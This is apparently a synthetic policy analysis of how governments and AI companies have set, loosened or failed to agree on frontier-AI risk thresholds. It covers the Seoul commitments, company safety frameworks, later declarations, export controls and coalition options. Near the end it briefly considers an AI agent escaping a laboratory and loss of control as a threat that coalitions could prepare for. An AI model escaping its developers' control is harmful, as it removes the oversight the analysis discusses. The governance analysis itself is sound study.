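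The British government explained its refusal only briefly. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but had refused to sign because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the declaration the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

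The United States gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign the summit's statement. The best guide is a speech in Paris by Vice President JD Vance, who wanted to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". The Law Gazette thought Britain and the United States had apparently refused for opposite reasons, Britain because the statement was too weak and the United States because it disliked regulation. Even the host, President Macron, said in his closing address that he favoured cutting red tape, although he thought trust required some regulation (DW).

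The Paris text had no thresholds when Britain and the United States refused to sign it, so their refusals don't explain the omission. Changes of government are a better explanation, since Britain had elected a new one in July 2024 and Donald Trump had taken office three weeks before the summit. But they don't account for the 25 other states that made the Seoul pledge, including France, which hosted the Paris summit and could have put thresholds on the agenda.

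A year later, both countries signed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. Its 89 endorsers are 87 countries, including China, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. They took note of a charter on access to AI, a platform for sharing successful uses, guiding principles on retraining workers and several similar initiatives. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text, and the words "threshold" and "risk" never appear. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. The United States had changed its mind about signing, but the new text also contained much less for it to object to.

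*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two further promises that companies made at the summit. They would publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and national security "with greater urgency than ever", but neither topic appeared in the official outcome.

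A month before the New Delhi summit, Jackson and colleagues compared the Seoul pledge with what existed and found that nobody had published a "single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds" of the kind the ministers wanted. This was still true in early December 2026. In July, Anterola and colleagues described the companies' thresholds as fragmented and difficult for outsiders to verify. Neither the Call for Control in September nor the Paris Declaration in November set common thresholds.

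### What the companies signed

The companies' promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was much more specific. The text, which a database of AI policy documents reproduces in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), names 16 signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework by the summit in France. In it, the company would:

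- set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable"
- explain how it chose them, with examples of situations that would be intolerable
- describe how it would keep risks below them
- set out what it would do if a model reached them

The company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

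That last promise attaches a consequence to crossing a threshold. Kestrel, the imaginary model from the first section, exceeded its risk threshold only if its weights were released. If Kestrel's developer had signed the commitments, it could offer the model through an API but could not release the weights. The Seoul ministers attached no such consequence to the thresholds they planned to identify.

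The companies agreed that their thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". The governments' pledge the next day could have led to such an agreement, but it didn't. With no international agreement to align with, each company set its own thresholds.

### Who delivered

Jackson and colleagues' survey of the frameworks that signatories had published by January 2026 covers twelve companies. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and two, Magic and Nvidia, joined the commitments later. The survey does not include IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. Some of these may have published something that the researchers did not count, but the best estimate is that about ten of the 16 original signatories kept the basic promise.

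Publishing a framework was only part of what was promised. METR's comparison of twelve policies, which Anterola and colleagues cite, is the best available count of what the frameworks contain.

| Element | Policies that have it, out of 12 | Promised in Seoul? |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of holding the company accountable | 12 | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes, though a company could use another kind |
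| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes |
| How often to evaluate models | 9 | No |

The promise to halt development is the hardest to keep, and the fewest policies include it. Even if all eight policies that include it belonged to original signatories, only half of the 16 would have published a condition for halting a model's development. A framework can also have thresholds for one danger but not another. According to Jackson and colleagues, xAI had thresholds for CBRN weapons but relied on a "basic refusal policy" for cyber attacks, meaning that its model should decline harmful requests. Such a policy doesn't specify how capable a model would have to be before refusals were no longer enough.

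### Commitments that companies later loosened

The signatories had agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Anthropic has since moved away from this. In February 2026 it dropped its cyber category, and its policy now relies on arguments about risk instead of test results specified in advance. Outsiders can judge whether those arguments are convincing, but they may well disagree.

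Developers can also loosen a commitment by making it depend on competitors. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. OpenAI similarly considers other developers' behaviour when it assesses the risk that its own model adds. A reasonable argument for this is that one company can prevent little harm by withholding a dangerous capability that is already freely available elsewhere. But Mengesha calls Anthropic's clause "a relaxation of commitments", and if every developer had one, the least careful company could set the standard for all of them.

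The lack of international thresholds makes this problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments, based on climate change, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is needed, they stop cooperating, even if they would all prefer to cooperate. To see why, suppose ten companies can each spend $1 million on a safeguard, and a disaster would cost each of them $5 million. If everyone knows that preventing the disaster takes all ten safeguards, and nine companies have paid, the tenth will pay too, because spending $1 million saves it $5 million.

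Now suppose that nobody knows how many companies have to pay, and every number from one to ten is equally likely. Each payment lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. In millions of dollars, that is worth

$$0.1 \times 5 = 0.5 \qquad \text{to the company that pays, and} \qquad 10 \times 0.5 = 5 \qquad \text{to all ten}$$

The group gains more from the payment than it costs, but the company would be better off keeping its million. Real companies also care about their reputations and consciences, so they may pay anyway. Still, a known threshold would make it easier for each of them to keep a costly promise, and the governments never provided one.

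None of this necessarily breaks the Seoul commitments. The signatories had said their approaches "may evolve", provided they announced changes and gave reasons. Anthropic published its new policy, so it can argue that it followed the rules. The commitments made it easy to notice when a company lowered its standards but did not prevent companies from doing so.

Mengesha proposes a stronger arrangement in which developers and governments would file dated plans with a public authority, describing what would trigger action and what they would then do. To make it expensive to ignore a commitment, a company might also put up a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The authority would, however, need some way of finding out that the trigger had been met.

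### Why companies did more than governments

Both groups were working towards the Paris summit, so the date alone can't explain the difference. But the companies had promised to publish a particular document, and anyone could check their websites in February 2025 to see whether they had. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of that month, which suggests that the deadline mattered. The ministers hadn't specified a document, who would write it or where it would be published, so nobody could identify which government was late.

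The companies also had an easier task, because each could write a framework alone, whereas 27 states and the EU had to agree with one another. The companies produced a dozen separate frameworks but no common thresholds, and if they had promised a single set, they might have failed as the governments did. Some governments, such as California's, have set thresholds when they could act alone. The record is therefore good evidence that promises are more likely to be kept when they are specific and one party can carry them out alone. It is weaker evidence that a more precise pledge would have brought 27 states to agree on a number.

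The companies may instead have acted because laws were coming. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, between the two summits, and its duties for general-purpose models were due to apply a year later. A company that expected to need a framework under the Act could publish it in time for the Paris summit with little extra work.

The dates only partly fit the explanation that companies published their frameworks because of European law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published first versions before the Seoul summit, so neither the pledge nor the Act's entry into force prompted those. Among the rest, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Naver of South Korea published frameworks although their main markets are outside the EU. Mistral, a French company directly subject to the Act, is missing from Jackson and colleagues' survey. If fear of European law were the main cause, we would expect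 Mistral to be more likely to publish than G42 or Naver. The pledge probably persuaded some companies to publish sooner, or to publish at all.

The summit seems to have spread the practice of writing frameworks for AI risk, but law better explains why the practice has lasted. California and the EU now expect large developers to have a framework, so a company can no longer abandon one as easily as it can rewrite a threshold. Jackson and colleagues mention that Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for regulators, which sets out risk tiers for cyber attacks. That document still covered cyber risk when the company dropped the category from its voluntary policy.

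### The pledges of autumn 2026

The Dumfries House Principles are the newest and least specific of these promises. King Charles invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, continued the talks in confidence and published ten principles on 4 December. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment and be safe, honest and transparent by design, and humans should stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles describe caution at the frontier as common sense, and also cover fairness, education and more fulfilling work.

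It isn't clear who has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse described the companies as signatories, but found it unclear how far the principles bind anyone. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names companies whose staff took part in the work but includes no list of signatories, no deadlines and no thresholds. If two companies finished equally dangerous models, and one released its model after a week of testing while the other waited six months, both could say they had been cautious, and nothing in the announcement would help an outsider contradict either.

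The foundation offers the principles as values and limits against which people can judge their choices, and says they are not meant "to prescribe a regulatory system". John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but said that engineers still had to put them into practice through testing, verification and monitoring. The principles are a step back from the Seoul commitments, which asked each company for thresholds, a document and a date, though it would be unfair to call them a failure because they contain no threshold.

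The White House accord, by contrast, has gained deadlines. It had none when six companies signed it in September, and Duball quoted Trump as calling it "morally binding". The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates in early December, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company should have | By |
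|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Its own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

These are specific tasks that each company can carry out alone, like the frameworks promised in Seoul, so the companies will probably complete most of them. The accord also improves on Seoul by requiring an outside auditor. The Seoul signatories only had to explain whether and how outsiders were involved in checking them.

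The deadlines are still voluntary, and LaCasse found no indication of what would happen to a company that missed one. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last item is also worded more weakly than the rest, since a company can "aim" to hold a meeting without holding it.

The larger weakness, which the Seoul commitments shared, is that each company will write its own standards. A company could also hire an auditor before it has standards to be audited against, because it promised to hire one by 31 December but has until the end of January to decide on the standards.

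## Whether thresholds can be shared without the United States and China

The six companies in the White House accord are all American, and most other developers of frontier models are American or Chinese. If neither the United States nor China accepts a threshold, other countries have to apply it to developers based abroad. Two of the four texts below have neither country's signature.

| | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
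|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | No, but attended | No | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Not at launch | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Commission | No |
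| Number of countries | 28 | 27 | 20 at launch, 21 a day later | 9 |

The United States and China did both sign the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, but it mentions neither risk nor thresholds.

Countries could still join the Call for Control after its launch on 21 September. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries had joined, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline.

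The Paris list also grew. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states, while the list that the Government of the Netherlands published the next day names nine, after Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined. Canada, France, Japan and Britain are the only G7 states on the longer list. The later version also adds "verification" to the areas where signatories want quick results.

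Canada is the only G7 member that signed all four texts. But the Call's launch list and the Paris list together contain 24 countries, five of them in the G7, so a coalition without the United States and China could be larger than either list alone.

Nine companies are on the later Paris list, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc reported that Google and Meta did not sign. Amazon, xAI and every Chinese developer are also missing. Google, Meta and xAI had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they don't object to voluntary safety promises in general. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, although his government did not sign.

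Only three of the nine companies (Mistral AI, Cohere and Synthesia) come from countries that signed. This matters because the signatories promised to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". For OpenAI, the obvious national authority is American, and the White House keeps its criteria for evaluating models secret. The declaration would not oblige OpenAI to follow a threshold set by France or Japan unless those countries' laws already required it to.

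### The dispute over access

In June 2026 the other G7 governments worried less about common limits than about whether they could use the best models at all. On 12 June, according to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported that the order barred all non-Americans from the models, even inside the United States, and that Anthropic had to suspend access for every customer. The administration cited a national security concern but did not specify it. Customers regained access on 1 July.

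The order worked much like a capability threshold, since the government had apparently decided that some models were too capable for foreigners to use. But no other country knew where the threshold was, so none could predict which model the government would restrict next.

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), John Kirton, who directs a research group on the G7 at the University of Toronto, described the order as the second of two shocks. The first was the release of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws in software, which had exposed how vulnerable the leaders' own computer systems were.

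The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models despite the restrictions. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the partners would use the models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that European access was in America's interest too, because "our financial systems are interconnected". She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

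The leaders published a much narrower agreement. The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* has one paragraph on frontier AI, in which the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to existing G7 groups. The statement does not mention thresholds or trusted partners.

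Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was blunter, saying in Dublin on his way to the summit that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". He told reporters that the Anthropic episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies.

A government can want a common limit and still decide not to press for one. Suppose that access to American models is worth $4 billion a year to a country, mainly because its banks and hospitals can find flaws before criminals do. A common limit would be worth even more, $5 billion a year. If the country presses Washington for the limit, it has a 10% chance of success, but its chance of losing access rises by 15 percentage points. In billions of dollars, the expected gain and loss are

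$$0.10 \times 5 = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.15 \times 4 = 0.6$$

so the country keeps quiet. If several countries press together and raise the chance of success to 30%, the expected gain is $1.5 billion, and pressing is worthwhile unless the risk to access rises a great deal too. The figures are invented, but they show why a government might sign a general appeal with twenty others and avoid asking for anything specific on its own.

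A trusted partners scheme could help or hinder the adoption of shared thresholds. The United States would need criteria for choosing partners, and these might include standards for protecting models from theft or testing them before use. The partners would then share some requirements, though the United States would have written them. But a partner that could lose its status would have a reason not to criticise American decisions about releasing models.

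Kirton was more hopeful that interests within the G7 were converging. He argued that American companies could not secure their own country, compete with China or protect children online without help from G7 partners, and that these companies did not want to comply with eight sets of rules. He also counted how often G7 members had kept their commitments on AI and quantum computing. The average over the years was 74%, with the United States at 76%. For commitments made at the 2025 summit, the average was 91%, with the United States at 84%.

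These results are good and count against the idea that the Trump administration ignores whatever it signs at a G7 summit. But a compliance rate depends on how demanding the commitments are. A government can keep a promise to discuss risks by holding a meeting. The G7 has never agreed on a threshold for frontier AI, so its record cannot show whether members would respect one. Kirton's remark that every G7 leader wants to stop China from winning the race also suggests that the group would find it hard to agree on limits with China.

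### China's position

China has addressed thresholds in its own documents, though it has not signed every international statement on them. In September 2024 a national standards committee published China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which proposed registering AI systems once their computing and reasoning abilities passed a certain threshold, but gave no figure. The second version, published a year later, proposed grading risks by a system's capability, where people use it and how widely. It covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so its list of severe risks is close to the one in the Paris Declaration.

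China's proposals for global governance center on the UN. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for testing and evaluation systems, tiered risk management, and sharing of threat information. At the plan's release, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. So access to AI is also a large part of China's case. Many governments that worry about American export controls would agree with Li about access, whatever they think of China's own rules.

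A more recent document, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is closer to the Seoul pledge. The conference is based in Beijing, and most of the document's contributors are Chinese, including people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the AI developer MiniMax. Its three leaders included Yi Zeng, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributors do not represent any country, but the involvement of so many large Chinese companies makes the document useful evidence of what Chinese experts can say in public.

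They define frontier AI by its capabilities and reject a fixed compute threshold. If a system's failure could have widespread consequences that are hard to reverse, they want it tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with "capability thresholds set in advance". They also want people to be able to take over, roll back or shut down such a system. They want countries to coordinate evaluations and verification so that outsiders can check whether safety commitments are being kept.

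This is close to what European, Canadian and British officials have said they want. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI and Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect both contributed to the document and backed the Paris Declaration. But the World Internet Conference treats fraud and other misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It puts catastrophic risks in a separate category and considers them too poorly understood to do more than prepare for. A Chinese negotiator who followed this order of priorities would probably accept thresholds for loss of control in principle but want to discuss the more pressing concerns first.

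The document also leaves out military AI, as most civilian agreements do. Yet the clearest limit that Washington and Beijing had agreed on by the end of 2024 was military. Their officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Understanding this limit doesn't require testing a model. A threshold for how much a model can help with biological weapons would be much harder to agree on, because each side would need to believe the other's test results.

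### The two powers at the Security Council

China and the United States can each veto a binding decision of the UN Security Council, so their views matter more there than at any summit. At the meeting on 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios warned against global governance. He was objecting to the forum as well as to thresholds, so a technically perfect threshold would not have resolved his objection.

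At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for testing throughout a system's life and said that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. He also wanted developing countries to have an equal part in making the rules.

On paper, China is more open than the United States to international limits on AI, but that does not make an agreement easier to reach. A government can easily endorse voluntary principles, and one that supports verification in general can still refuse to let foreign inspectors into a laboratory. China also did not sign the Call for Control, although the Call's proposals for the UN fit Chinese policy fairly well. The American refusal is clearer, but the US government has shown that it can stop a model within days when it wants to. The coalition would benefit from both China's willingness to discuss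 common limits and America's willingness to enforce one, but at present each country offers only one of these.

### How many models a coalition could reach

The case against going ahead without the United States and China starts from where frontier developers are based. Suppose ten models have crossed a shared capability threshold. Six are American, and their developers sell access to them worldwide. Two more are American but used only by their developers' staff. One is Chinese with public weights, and one is French. A coalition that includes France can control the development of only the French model, though its members can also set conditions for selling access to the six American models in their own markets. They can do little about the other three, and the two used only by staff may be the most capable.

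So the objection is strongest for loss of control during development, and weaker for crimes that people commit with a commercial service. Britain is a partial exception among possible coalition members, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, though its parent company is American.

Markets give the coalition its main source of power, but a larger market helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example, a company with $2 billion in revenue lost 3% wherever it used cyber filters, and a separate regional version cost $10 million a year. Suppose that a coalition requires the filters and accounts for half of that revenue. The company can use them everywhere for $60 million, or only in the coalition for

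$$0.03 \times 1{,}000 + 10 = 40$$

million dollars. It would still split the market. Only if the coalition accounted for more than about 83% of its revenue would it be cheaper to use the filters everywhere. The coalition can protect its own customers in this way, but a criminal elsewhere could still use the unfiltered version against them.

### Testing capacity and chips

Britain's AI Security Institute gives the coalition a second advantage. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and recruiting strong technical staff into government for less than companies pay. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The coalition therefore has people who could run a common test and interpret the results.

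But the institute cannot compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, and they think its access before release has been under threat. The June export controls exposed another weakness. An order barring all foreigners from a model would also bar British government testers unless it contained an exception, so Anthropic could have to refuse them access even if it wanted to cooperate.

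Members can reduce this dependence a little by working together. The November statement by Britain and Norway, published by the Cabinet Office, covers computing infrastructure as well as testing. Shared computing power would let them run larger tests on models whose weights they can get, but it would not give them weights that an American company keeps private.

The third advantage is in the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and German firms supply equipment and materials that are hard to replace. The Netherlands signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration. In principle, these countries could refuse to supply chipmakers unless the developers that use the chips accepted a threshold.

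Coalition members have used their power over the chip supply chain alongside the United States to restrict China, but using it against the United States would be much harder. ASML's machines contain American components, so the American government could retaliate through the same supply chain. It could also cut the coalition off from American models. Refusing to sell new machines would take years to affect the supply of chips, and developers could keep training models with the chips they already had. The supply chain probably gives the coalition more influence in negotiations over a future treaty than over any model now in training.

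### Agreements with companies and with California

A coalition can also deal with developers directly. Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to The Straits Times. Three large American companies had already signed in Paris, although their government had not. If these companies agreed to the coalition's threshold, it would cover their models wherever they trained them, including models they do not sell.

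Such an agreement would still be voluntary, and it would leave out Google and Meta unless they changed their minds. American law could also undermine it. If a company had promised to notify Britain about a dangerous model, the US government might regard the details as a national security matter.

California is another possible partner. Several of the leading American developers have their headquarters there, and its law already applies to models during training. The EU, Britain and Canada could try to match California's definitions without waiting for a federal agreement. This would bring some unreleased American models under a shared legal threshold, which no coalition of foreign markets can do. But the shared threshold would last only as long as Congress and the courts left the state's law in place, and California's threshold triggers reporting and planning rather than a halt.

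### Thresholds that trigger a coalition's own response

Some thresholds would be useful even if no developer changed its behaviour. For example, coalition members could agree that when any model can break into a defended network unaided, they will warn hospitals, banks and power companies within 24 hours and help them fix the most exposed systems within 30 days. A Chinese or American model with public weights could trigger this response, because members could download and test it without anyone's permission. They would need a test, a list of people to call and money for the repairs.

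Such an agreement would have been useful in November 2026. Burnham said AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, and that there had been more such attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. A joint response might have helped some of the targets prepare, though it would not have prevented the release of the models involved.

The same approach helps less with loss of control. Members can prepare for an agent that escapes from a laboratory by agreeing on contacts and ways to isolate affected systems. But a threshold that only triggers preparation does not reduce the chance of an escape, and members may learn about the model only after it has escaped. In its letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If that is right, the greatest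 danger to the coalition comes from the most capable models, which it has little power over.

### The 2027 presidencies

Each side of this dispute will chair a forum next year. The United States takes over the G7, which wrote the 2023 code, so the administration that rejects global governance will set the group's agenda. The administration may prefer to discuss access and cyber defence. Britain takes over the G20, whose members include both the United States and China, along with India, Brazil and the rest of the G7.

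Two articles from Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, each reflect one of the two strategies open to Britain. In October, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that middle powers increasingly realise they need to cooperate, and that Britain should help them. In December, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) described the G20 presidency as a chance to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but said that Britain "needs the US and China on board".

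The December argument is right about loss of control, since the coalition can't govern American and Chinese laboratories. But if Britain needs both signatures, either power can insist on a weaker text before it signs. The New Delhi declaration is a recent example of how little may be left. China might accept capability thresholds in general terms while the United States refuses the word "thresholds", or both might accept a principle of human control without any test of whether it is met.

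Britain could first agree a specific threshold with willing countries, including a test, a figure and a required response, and then propose it to the G20. If the United States and China accepted only the duty to warn other governments, the coalition could still keep the full version. Going to the G20 first would be riskier, because its leaders do not meet in Manchester until late November 2027, and the coalition would lose most of a year waiting to find out whether either power would sign.
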